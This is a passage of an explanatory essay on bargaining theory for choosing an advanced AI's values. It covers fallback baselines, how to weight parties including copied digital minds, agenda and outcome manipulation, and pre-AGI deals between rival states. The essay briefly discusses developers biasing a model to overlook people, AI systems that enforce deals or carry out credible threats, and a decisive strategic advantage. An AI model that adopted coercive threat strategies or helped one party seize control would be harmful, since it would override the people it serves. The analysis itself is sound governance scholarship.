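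A compromise can sometimes mostly satisfy groups that make demands on the whole world. Forethought describes people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom, who could agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise. If each side were 90% satisfied with that society, the Nash solution would choose it from the worst-outcome baseline. From the random-dictator baseline, it would choose a lottery with about a 58% chance of the compromise and otherwise the majority's favourite outcome.

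Groups that resemble each other may be the least able to reach such compromises. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but want people to worship different gods. Each of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, an environmentalist, than with the other. A minority that wants the whole world to follow a different version of the majority's religion may therefore have more to fear from the choice of baseline than one whose aims are unrelated to the majority's.

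#### Poor but numerous groups

A group with 45% of the people and 2% of the resources has by far the most to gain from leaving the status quo. With square-root satisfaction, the equal endowment, the random-dictator point and the average-utility veil all give it at least 40%. Maximin gives it 50%, the most of any baseline, because maximin ignores how many people are on each side.

That advantage reverses once the group exceeds half of the population. At 60%, maximin still gives the group 50%, while an equal endowment gives it 60% and the average-utility veil 69%.

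The equal endowment is safer for a group whose size is uncertain or whose satisfaction is hard to measure. With linear satisfaction, the average-utility veil would give a group nothing at 49% of the population and everything at 51%, while its share under the equal endowment would grow by only two percentage points.

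## Choices that every baseline leaves open

In their pure forms, all three alternatives to the status quo pass the test for power bias. None of them uses present holdings as an input, so swapping people's holdings while keeping their values fixed does not change the result.

Each calculation needs inputs besides the baseline. Somebody has to list the parties and weight them, decide which questions to settle together, and list the available outcomes. If the parties bargain, somebody also has to pick the rule that divides the gains. The test holds these choices fixed, but in practice people with power may make them.

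### Who is a party, and how much each one counts

Bargaining weights can be assigned to people or to value systems. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population and wants resources for its own purposes, with satisfaction proportional to its share of them. If bargaining starts from the random-dictator point and each person has equal weight, the minority gets 20% of the resources. If each registered value system instead has an equal chance of being dictator and equal weight, the minority and the majority each get half. If the minority then registers as four sects with identical aims, it holds four of the five registered value systems and gets 80%.

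If each group is weighted by its number of members, splitting a group changes neither the minority's total chance in the lottery nor the weighted Nash solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the Nash solution's immunity to splitting *clone independence*. They contrast it with the rule of following the moral theory one finds most probable. Under that rule, a theory with 60% credence would lose to one with 40% if the first were split into two versions with 30% each.

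John Harsanyi pointed out that equal weights can also penalise people for joining forces. If three people divide 100 units and get nothing without a deal, each receives about 33. If two of them bargain as one party, the pair gets 50 units, or 25 each.

Clone independence applies only to groups with identical views. Suppose two similar denominations make up 25% and 15% of the population, and a designer merges them into one party. If the larger denomination decides what the merged party wants, it controls 40% of the resources instead of 25%, and the smaller one controls nothing. A large group therefore has a reason to insist that similar, smaller groups share its values.

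#### Copies, future people and animals

Counting people removes the incentive to register twice, but people can still gain weight by creating more people. The forum post *Ideas wanted* asks what "one person, one vote" would mean if software could run human minds and copy them at will. If one of 100 people made 900 copies of themselves, that person and the copies would have about 90% of the weight. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses mass-produced digital minds that might have stronger claims to resources and influence than any human.

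One remedy is to divide the original person's weight equally among that person and the 900 copies, so that together they have 1%. This extends clone independence from value systems to minds. But a copy that has lived separately for decades may have its own values and would still have only 1/901 of a person's weight. The same rule applied to children would make parents give up some of their weight with every birth. A designer who treats copies and children differently needs to explain why. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) caution that present human norms may not suit digital minds.

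Future people raise a different problem, because their existence and values may depend on what the AI does. Suppose it could bring about either of two civilisations, each full of people who would be glad that it chose theirs. If future people count in proportion to their numbers, the votes of whichever civilisation the AI chose would justify that choice. If future people don't count, their interests matter only as far as people alive now care about them. Democratic theorists face a related *boundary problem* about who should have a vote. A collection from the Institute for Futures Studies (2022) includes essays on representing future generations and on whether older people's votes should count for less.

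The bargaining weight given to animals could decide the outcome almost by itself. Farmed chickens would outweigh humanity if each had the same weight as a person, but they would have hardly any influence if they counted together as one party among thousands. Someone would also have to estimate their utilities, because chickens can't report which gambles they prefer.

#### Changing who gets counted

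Any method of combining a society's values requires decisions about who counts, how to measure their values and how to combine them. Someone has to make these decisions before the combined values exist, so those values can't settle them. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people could exploit these decisions.

A designer may have several defensible options, such as counting the values people hold now or the ones they would hold after long reflection. Baum worries that a designer could work out which defensible option leads to the result they want and adopt it for that reason. This would be hard to detect, since the designer could offer a good argument for the choice.

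Outsiders can exploit a rule after the designers have fixed it. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The first builds an AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive. The second then kills the first country's population, so the AI follows the values of the killers.

Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the world's population if they had not been subjected to genocide. Baum notes that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so a headcount of living people gives those values less weight than they would have had without the genocide. The test for power bias does not detect this because it takes the present population as given.

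A designer could remove the incentive for future killings by recording people's values and still counting those of anyone who is later murdered. That would not correct for past killings, and nobody knows what the population would have been without them. Baum also points out that some ways of changing the result are good, such as teaching ethics or campaigning for women's suffrage. Distinguishing them from the bad ones requires a moral standard that does not come from adding up everyone's values.

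### Which decisions the parties settle together

A bargain can cover one decision at a time or many at once. The two moral theories Jenny was torn between did much better when one bargain covered both her dilemma about killing and her budget than when each was settled separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the following values, with utilitarianism first.

| Use of the budget | Kill one | Let two die |
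|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Spending the budget on extinction risk adds 19 for utilitarianism and subtracts 1 for common-sense morality. Refusing to kill adds 19 for common-sense morality and subtracts 1 for utilitarianism. Deciding each question by a separate coin toss gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance, for an average of (0, 0). A joint bargain settles each question in favor of the theory to which it matters more, which gives (9, 9).

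The benefit can be larger for the weaker side. If utilitarianism had 25% of Jenny's credence, separate lotteries would be worth −5 to it and 5 to common-sense morality. Bargaining over both decisions from the random-dictator point would still lead to (9, 9), as it does whenever each theory has at least about 20% of the weight.

Most of the other baselines are also sensitive to this choice. If the two theories' values are on a common scale, a maximin chooser who considers each decision separately also tosses two coins, but one who considers the decisions together picks (9, 9). With equal endowments, Ana and Ben could not have traded computing time for land if they had bargained over each resource separately. A chooser behind the veil who maximises average utility is the exception, because the averages for separate decisions add up when the issues are independent. Jenny's issues are independent,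 so this chooser reaches (9, 9) either way.

Someone who controls the agenda could therefore block a compromise by keeping issues apart, or could add an issue on which a minority would give up a lot to avoid losing. Suppose a minority with 20% of the weight values freedom of worship as much as having all the resources, while the majority would gain only a hundredth as much from suppressing that worship as from having all the resources. If a constitution already protects worship and the parties bargain only over resources, starting from the random-dictator point, the minority keeps its freedom and gets 20% of the resources. If worship is also up for negotiation, then under the Nash solution the minority keeps its freedom but the majority gets all the resources.

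Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the most comprehensive version of a decision as the most fundamental, but nobody can use it in practice, and there is no privileged way to divide it into smaller decisions. They count this against the Nash approach. An AI might be able to consider far more decisions at once than Jenny can, which would make good trades easier to find, but the designer would still have to specify which rights cannot be traded away.

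### Which outcomes are on the table

Options that nobody would choose can still affect the result. Under the worst-outcome baseline, the solution moved from (15, 9) to (10, 10) when Abdullah received the proposal to inject rats with random chemicals. The second number in each pair is the value to the view on which only humans count. Someone who held that view would therefore have a reason to submit the rat proposal, even while hoping that Abdullah would reject it.

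The rat proposal does not affect the random-dictator point because neither view ranks it first. With equal weights, the lottery gives (20, 0) and (10, 10) equal chances, so the fallback is (15, 5). The Nash solution is about (16.1, 7). Giving each view half the budget also makes the fallback (15, 5) if benefits are proportional to money.

A terrible option does move the random-dictator point if it is somebody's favourite. Suppose Abdullah receives another proposal, worth (20.1, −90), that would help slightly more animals than the second one but harm people enormously. The fallback becomes (15.05, −40), and the Nash solution becomes (20, 0). The humans-only view loses everything it had gained, even though Abdullah does not fund the new proposal. Taking each party's worst outcome only from the Pareto frontier does not help, because the new proposal is on the frontier.

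The veil has no fallback that a bad option could shift, but adding a bad option can still change the choice by changing the scale. Suppose a designer makes the two views comparable by setting each one's worst available outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Among the first three proposals, the third has the highest average, at 0.7. Adding the rat proposal shrinks the differences between the others on the animal-inclusive view's scale. The first proposal now averages 0.93 and the third 0.91, so the chooser switches to the first.

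Excluding every unavailable or unattractive option would also discard useful information. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, compare two policies for five children. One gives four of them 1,001 toys each and lets the fifth die. The other gives the four 1,000 toys each and saves the fifth. The first policy wins four votes to one. Seeing that the fifth child has more at stake requires a comparison with unavailable outcomes, such as one of the other four dying. But under the same method, whips that nobody will ever use can affect how many cookies Bob gets.

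An AI system may itself list the parties and the possible actions. In one of the prompts that Levine and colleagues used to simulate a negotiation, the model first identifies everyone involved and then lists possible actions, including creative ones that the scenario does not mention. A developer who trained the model to overlook some people or actions could influence the agreement without changing the bargaining rule.

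### Which rule divides the gains

The Nash solution is one of several ways to choose a deal once the parties have a fallback. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another in 1975. Their rule gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get without leaving anyone below their fallback. A third rule gives every party the same absolute gain, or as close to it as possible.

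Suppose the first party's favourite outcome is worth (1, 0), a compromise is worth (0.5, 1), and both parties get 0 if they disagree. Their weights are equal, and they can choose any lottery between the two options.

| Rule | Probability of the compromise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | (0.5, 1) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67% | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Equal gains | 67% | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Equal gains, with the second party's utilities doubled | 40% | (0.8, 0.4) in the original units |

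Equal gains is a poor rule for value systems because its result changes when a party measures its utility in different units, as the last row shows. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not have this problem, but each meets a different further condition. The Nash solution stays the same when options it did not choose are removed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution never leaves a party worse off because its opportunities have improved. Garrido-Merchán describes choosing between such rules as "choosing an axiom, not an optimiser". In the pie example, the cautious party gets a third under the Nash solution and about 38% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

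With two parties, this choice has a limited effect. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, sets each party's fallback at 0 and its best possible result at 1, and proves that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are furthest apart in the problem shown in the table. Maximising the sum of utilities can give a very different result. If one party's favourite is worth (1, 0.01) and the other's is worth (0, 1), both bargaining rules give the parties about half each, but the sum is highest when the first party gets its favourite.

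The rule also matters less when the fallback leaves little to divide. If the parties in the table bargained from an even lottery over their favourites, (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), the fallback would be (0.75, 0.5). No deal would improve on that for both of them, so all three rules would leave them there. This assumes that the second party, which is indifferent among options worth 1 to it, would pick the compromise. With a status quo fallback of (70, 10) and 100 units to divide, all three rules give (80, 20), so changing the rule would not remove the power bias.

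With more than two parties, the rules differ in how they treat the number and size of parties. If every party must get the same fraction of its largest possible gain, neither splitting a party into identical copies nor changing its size affects the outcome. If the baseline gives every party nothing, a value system with one adherent would get as much as one with a billion. The weighted Nash solution also resists splitting, but it gives larger groups more.

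People's intuitions don't settle which bargaining solution to use. Steinerberger cites an experiment in which people preferred something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but Moore and colleagues' participants favoured the product that the Nash solution maximises.

#### Coin tosses and rational choice

A different objection applies to both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose two people want a single prize that they cannot divide, and they get nothing if they disagree. Both rules require them to toss a coin rather than give the prize to one of them outright. A group that follows either rule must therefore prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

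This violates the standard conditions for ranking gambles, which also define each party's utility. Under those conditions, an even gamble is worth the average of its two results, and an average cannot be higher than both. Peitler and Schlag prove that no ranking that meets the conditions always selects the Nash solution or always selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Their argument extends to any efficient rule that gives the parties equal expected utility when their positions are symmetrical. Their manuscript dates from 2024 and appeared online in September 2026, but economists have known the result since the 1960s.

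Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, proposes a rule that avoids the conflict. It divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get, and picks the outcome with the highest sum of these ratios. The rule still treats the two people alike, because it allows giving the prize to either of them. It drops only the requirement that their expected results be equal. Peitler compares this to professional arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

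Peitler's rule would be risky for minorities. If two parties with fallbacks of zero divide 100 units and value every unit equally, the rule with equal weights ranks all divisions equally, including (100, 0). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives everything to the majority. The minority would be safe only if its fallback guaranteed it a share. The rule also depends on each party's best available outcome, so somebody could influence the result by adding an attractive option.

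It is unclear whether a group should have to satisfy the conditions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the Nash approach violates one of them but do not consider this an objection in itself. Peitler replies that a coin toss seems fair partly for reasons the theory should set aside. People may value the toss itself, in which case their utilities should include that value. A toss also limits the damage a biased arbitrator can do, but Peitler assumes the arbitrator is unbiased. That assumption is hard to accept when a company or government is choosing an AI's objectives.

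Preferring the toss creates a practical problem, however. After one person has won, a group that still ranked tossing above giving the winner the prize would want to toss again. An AI that followed the Nash solution would have to keep to the first result, on the grounds that the loser has already had a fair chance.

### Whether the arbitrariness has only moved

One could conclude that the three baselines replace one arbitrary starting point with several arbitrary settings. *The Specification Trap* argues that selecting one policy from the Pareto frontier requires hidden weights, arbitrary tie-breaking or a human judgement each time. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that democratic ways of setting an AI's values run into impossibility results such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.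 Peitler and Schlag avoid Arrow's result by relaxing one of two conditions, and get a different rule depending on which one they relax. They conclude that no single rule suits every situation, and warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

These points are true but are a weak defence of the status quo baseline, because in a simulated bargain among billions of people it also needs a list of parties, an agenda, a set of outcomes and a bargaining rule. Replacing it removes the dependence on present holdings but leaves these choices open. The alternatives also add some choices, such as what counts as a resource and how much the veil hides.

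The remaining choices can also be fairer than inherited power without being neutral. A rule that gives each person equal weight, and makes copies share one person's weight, names no one in particular. People can debate it publicly and adopt it before anyone calculates the result. LaCroix argues that aligning AI with many people requires better ways to distribute authority and hold designers to account, as well as better algorithms. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that the conditions under which people deliberate matter as much as the outcome, and that real conflicts of value should stay visible. A published weight or agenda meets that standard better than a disagreement point that nobody chose openly.

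A general rule can still be chosen to favour someone if the people choosing it can foresee who will benefit. A company that planned to run billions of digital minds would know whom "one mind, one weight" favoured. Few people could predict whether the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would help them more than the Nash solution, so an open choice between those two is much easier to trust. Designers could commit to the settings before measuring anyone's values, then publish what each defensible alternative would have produced. A wide range of weights leads to the same compromise in Jenny's case, but with copied minds the choice of weight could give one person's values 1% of the influence or 90%.

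## Whether those who hold power would accept an egalitarian baseline

A fair baseline can still fail if those who would lose most from it refuse to take part. In the example of dividing 100 units from a fallback of (70, 10), an equal baseline would give the stronger party 50, less than its fallback of 70. A self-interested party will refuse, or will sign and then break the agreement when it can. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* states that people's intuitions favour an equal say for everyone, but that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power".

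The status quo also has a moral defence, because people earned some of what they hold. If two people have the same income and one saves half of it, a baseline that ignores wealth treats the savings as a windfall.

### Bargaining from actual power

The economist James Buchanan built a theory of the social contract on the point about refusal. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines people without laws who divide their effort between producing goods, stealing them and guarding against theft. Eventually nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the *natural distribution*, which serves as the disagreement point for every later contract. Everyone can gain by disarming, because they no longer waste effort on attack and defence, but they do not necessarily negotiate as equals.

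This starting point rewards the power to disrupt as well as the power to produce. Someone who lives better by stealing than by working will respect property only in return for a payment, so the first contract may have to include a transfer to the poor. But if the strong are powerful enough, the weak may agree to work as slaves for slightly more than they could keep in anarchy. Buchanan includes slavery to make the theory general, and the case shows that mutual benefit is weak evidence that a deal is fair.

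In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan discusses existing societies and insists that "we start from here". He denies that this is a moral defence of the present, since almost everyone would prefer some other arrangement. But anyone who wants to impose a different distribution has to explain who has the right to do so. This question is awkward for the designer of an egalitarian AI, who would need a great deal of power to override everyone else's.

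Buchanan's account favours the rich less than it first appears, because each person's fallback is what they could keep without law, which may be much less than they own. Suppose A would have 10 units in anarchy and B would have 2, and disarming raises these to 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that a return to anarchy would leave each of them with 6. A may then offer to move to 13 and 9 to keep the peace. Splitting the gains over the new fallback equally would give each of them 11, so A's offer still preserves part of the old advantage. Buchanan expects such offers mainly from people who own property, since skills are harder to take away. A company that owns data centres relies on courts, police and a power grid, so its fallback could be worth much less than the assets on its balance sheet.

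However, A has no reason to concede anything while it trusts the state to keep enforcing 15 and 7. Buchanan thinks a determined enough government can maintain almost any distribution, and that the danger for A is that the enforcers become reluctant. An AI that always enforced its owner's claims would remove that danger, and with it much of the reason for powerful people to compromise.

### Leaving out what people gained by coercion

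The philosopher David Gauthier agreed that people should bargain knowing who they are and what they have, but he thought some of what they have should not count. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he imagines someone who seizes the products of his labour and then proposes a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

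Gauthier therefore adds a condition, the *Lockean proviso*, which forbids people to improve their position through dealings that make someone else worse off. As Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints?*, the other person is worse off if they have less than they would have had in your absence. Raiding a neighbour's crops violates the proviso, but declining to help with the harvest does not. People come to the bargain with a right to their own bodies and abilities, to the fruits of their labour, and to whatever they acquired without taking advantage of anyone.

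Suppose that 25 of the stronger party's 70 units come from raiding the weaker party. Without the raids, the fallback would be (45, 35). An agreement still adds 20 units. Sharing them equally gives (55, 45), compared with (80, 20) under the status quo baseline and (50, 50) under an equal endowment.

The proviso protects the saver and also lets differences in talent and luck affect the result. It reduces power bias but doesn't eliminate it, because swapping two parties' honestly acquired holdings would still change the outcome.

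Lehning objects that Gauthier promises to derive morality from agreement but assumes a set of rights that nobody agreed to. He proposes that people agree on their starting positions before they bargain. But that earlier agreement would need its own disagreement point, so the same problem would recur. Applying Gauthier's proviso to real fortunes would also mean tracing centuries of conquest and inheritance. Rawls doubts that anyone can say what a person would have had outside society, and his doubt seems especially apt for AI companies, whose models learn from text that millions of other people wrote.

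Even if today's wealth was earned entirely fairly, that doesn't settle who should control what AI makes available later. Suppose the stronger party owns 7 units today, the weaker party owns 1, and AI will add 92 that nobody has earned yet. Leaving present holdings alone and dividing the rest equally gives (53, 47). The argument from fair earnings supports this 6-unit gap, which is much smaller than the 60-unit gap in (80, 20).

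Gauthier also expects people to accept the proviso only towards those they hope to benefit from cooperating with. A group that could build a superintelligence and then manage without everyone else would not have that reason to accept it.

### Predicting a deal and judging it

Buchanan's baseline is mainly useful for predicting what people will agree to, and Gauthier's is meant for judging whether the result is fair. A prediction has to include every advantage that a party would really use, even stolen ones, while a judgement about fairness can leave some out. It is a mistake to infer that the strong deserve more because they would reject a smaller share, or that they will comply because the terms are fair.

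A designer can use actual fallbacks to determine which deals are possible and an egalitarian baseline to guide the choice among them. If the real fallback is (70, 10), the stronger party must get at least 70 units. The possible deal closest to an even split is therefore (70, 30), or perhaps (71, 29) to give the stronger party some reason to sign. The weaker party would get about three times its fallback. The threat of refusal can thus justify a minimum of 70 units for the stronger party, but not the further 10 that the Nash solution adds.

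The stronger party might still hold out for 80, knowing that the weaker party would rather have 20 than 10. To get (71, 29), the weaker party or the designer has to be able to refuse anything less and convince the stronger party that it can.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

The stronger party's refusal is rational only because it knows that it is stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers rivals who don't yet know which of them will be stronger, in the period before an *intelligence explosion*. During the explosion, AI progress would become extremely fast, perhaps giving one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. Until then, the rivals would actually have the ignorance of their own position that Rawls asked people to imagine.

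In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of winning. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so having ten times as much always adds 1. Winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, worth about 3.7, so both much prefer it to the gamble.

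An even split is better for both sides than the gamble as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. The last column of the table applies the Nash formula, with equal weights, to the same figures.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Would both accept an even split? | Its share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | yes | 50% |
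| 70% | 6% | yes | 69% |
| 90% | 40% | yes | 88% |
| 95% | 63% | no | 94% |
| 99% | 91% | no | 98% |

Parties that would accept an even split may still not reach one by bargaining. The Nash solution gives each side a share close to its chance of winning, and the Center on Long-Term Risk cites the political scientist James Fearon for a similar claim that states should settle roughly in line with those chances. Bargaining under uncertainty therefore favours expected power instead of present power. Still, uncertainty gives egalitarians a chance to get an even split accepted, which they lack when the stronger party has 70 units for certain. A country with a 90% chance of winning would take half if the only alternative were to race.

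The more the parties dislike risk, the more unequal their chances of winning can be before the stronger side rejects an even split. If utility were the square root of resources, the stronger side would reject an even split once its chance of winning passed about 70%. If utility were proportional to resources, it would reject one at any chance above 50%. People who value every extra galaxy equally would therefore be the hardest to persuade.

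The example also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 63% of the resources, and no deal would be possible.

Delay makes agreement harder even if nobody can tell whom it will favour. At even odds, the two sides together need only 2% of the resources to be as well off as they would be with the gamble, which leaves 98% as the gain from a deal. If next year's research will raise one side's chance to 90%, with either side equally likely to benefit, the gain will then fall to 60%. Forethought proves that, on these assumptions, waiting never increases the expected gain. If the two sides always divided the gain in the same proportion, the side that was behind would want to settle early and the leader would have a reason to hold out. The side behind could overcome this by offering the leader a larger share.

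An early deal of this kind equalises only the contenders. Most of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China, and a country with no chance of winning has no leverage except the trouble it can cause. The contenders also know their own values, so they could agree on equal shares for their two governments and ignore everyone who shares the values of neither. Forethought accepts that this is only a partial veil, but expects more evenly matched uncertainty to produce agreements closer to those that would maximise overall welfare.

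### Keeping a deal and escaping a bad one

Once one side discovers that it can win, it could double its resources from 5,000 to 10,000 by breaking the agreement. No court could force the United States or China to keep the agreement, and sanctions would hardly matter to a country about to control almost everything.

Forethought suggests several ways to keep such a deal. The two sides could grow at the same pace, watch each other and retaliate against small violations before either gets far ahead. They could build AI systems that enforce the terms even against the country that built them, or jointly build an AI-controlled force stronger than either side. All of these require each side to verify what the other is doing, which could be difficult because a decisive technology might be easy to develop in secret. Forethought is unsure whether any of them would work but leans towards thinking some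 would.

A shorter agreement would be easier to accept. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, allowed a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But an agreement with an end date encourages both sides to race for a better position before it expires, and the next agreement would reflect whatever power they had by then.

The main objection to early deals is that people would make permanent decisions before they were wise enough. They might later realise that their reasoning was bad from the start, for instance because they sold their claim on future resources without grasping what they could have done with it. Forethought distinguishes this from ordinary regret. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but has not made a mistake.

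Forethought would consider letting people make such deals only if they could show they understood the stakes. It also suggests restricting harmful uses of the resources and voiding deals that were clearly misjudged given what the parties could have known. The parties could name a future AI model in advance to decide whether to void a deal. They would have to word this provision carefully, since whoever turned out to be winning would have a strong incentive to argue that the deal had been a mistake.

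Another safeguard is a cap on how much anyone can stake, such as 10% of their eventual claim. Forethought proposes this for individuals, but it would also suit the two rivals. If each promised the other 10% of its winnings, the winner would end up with 9,000 units and the loser with about 1,000. At even odds, each side would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an even split. Both sides would agree to it even if one had a 98% chance of winning, and the winner would gain only 1,000 units by breaking its promise. The result is far from equal, but it protects the loser from being left with almost nothing.

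In replies to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the paper, some readers proposed different deals. OscarD suggested that the two countries build a single AI together and give each country influence in its moral parliament, because two armed blocs dividing up space might fight. This would solve much of the enforcement problem, although the parliament would still need weights and a fallback. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the bargaining theory discussed earlier, suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser successors to work out the terms. That lowers the risk of locking in foolish terms but gives the stronger side more room to reinterpret the agreement. Michael Dickens argued that countries able to cooperate this well should first agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe.

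### Threats made for leverage

So far, each party's fallback has been what it would get by pursuing its own interests. A party can also choose its fallback strategically, by threatening to hurt the other side if the talks fail. Such a party wants the harm only as leverage, unlike someone who sincerely wants others to suffer.

Suppose two parties would each have 40 of the 100 units without a deal, so they settle on (50, 50). The first party then invents a weapon that can destroy 30 of the other's units, though using it would lose the first party 10 of its own. If it commits to using the weapon when talks fail, the fallback becomes (30, 10) and the Nash solution becomes (60, 40). The first party gains 10 units without using the weapon.

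Diffractor's forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes this problem in the *CoCo value* (short for cooperative-competitive value). With two parties, this rule sets the fallback by having each side try to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, then splits the gains from agreement equally. If you acquire a way to harm me that costs you nothing and that I would pay $1,000 to avoid, I end up paying you $500, so everyone has a reason to invent more harmful weapons.

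Diffractor proposes that each side's fallback should be its best response to what the other would do if negotiations broke down. In the example, the first party would have no reason to spend 10 units on destroying someone else's property, so the fallback returns to (40, 40) and the deal to (50, 50). More precisely, the fallback is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the parties may coordinate their actions using a shared random signal and neither can gain by departing from its part.

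The proposal drops one of the conditions behind the CoCo value, that having more options never leaves a party worse off. Diffractor defends this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. A sensible opponent swerves if your car was built without a steering wheel, but can demand that you sometimes swerve if it has one, so the extra option can leave you worse off.

The rule works best against threats that would badly hurt the party carrying them out. The table compares it with Gauthier's proviso, assuming that each party would have 40 units if the other were absent.

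| What the first party could do if talks fail | Fallback if it does so | Nash solution | Does the best-response rule exclude it? | Does the proviso exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 30 of the other's units at a cost of 10 | (30, 10) | (60, 40) | yes | yes |
| Destroy 30 of the other's units at no cost | (40, 10) | (65, 35) | not necessarily | yes |
| Seize 30 of the other's units | (70, 10) | (80, 20) | no | yes |

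A party that loses nothing by destroying things is indifferent about doing so, so destroying and refraining both count as best responses. Diffractor acknowledges the broader problem that a game can have many equilibria and the rule does not determine which one to use. Seizing property survives the rule for a simpler reason, which is that a party that can take 30 units and keep them would do so. The natural distribution in Buchanan's theory is an equilibrium of this kind. A threat-resistant rule can therefore remove bluffs and spite while leaving most of the bias toward the powerful in place.

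With more than two parties, the rule must also specify what each possible coalition could achieve, which depends on whether everyone else unites, fights or acts alone. Diffractor presents the proposal as a direction for further work, not a solution.

A commenter on the post doubts that threats can be dismissed as bluffs because carrying them out would harm the agent making them, since the agent might still benefit from a policy of following through. If AI systems could verifiably commit to such policies, their threats would be more credible than most human ones. The commenter also points out that parties could change their own preferences before bargaining to get a better equilibrium. For instance, a party might make itself sincerely enjoy the harm it threatens, and a random-dictator baseline calculated from true preferences would then reward it too.

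Excluding threats from a calculated fallback also doesn't stop anyone from threatening the whole project, for example by promising to sabotage data centres unless the AI gives their values more weight. Developers can remove the incentive by committing never to concede to such threats, but only if the people making them believe the commitment. If they don't, some may carry out their threats, and Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that executed threats could cause the outcomes that many groups most want to avoid.
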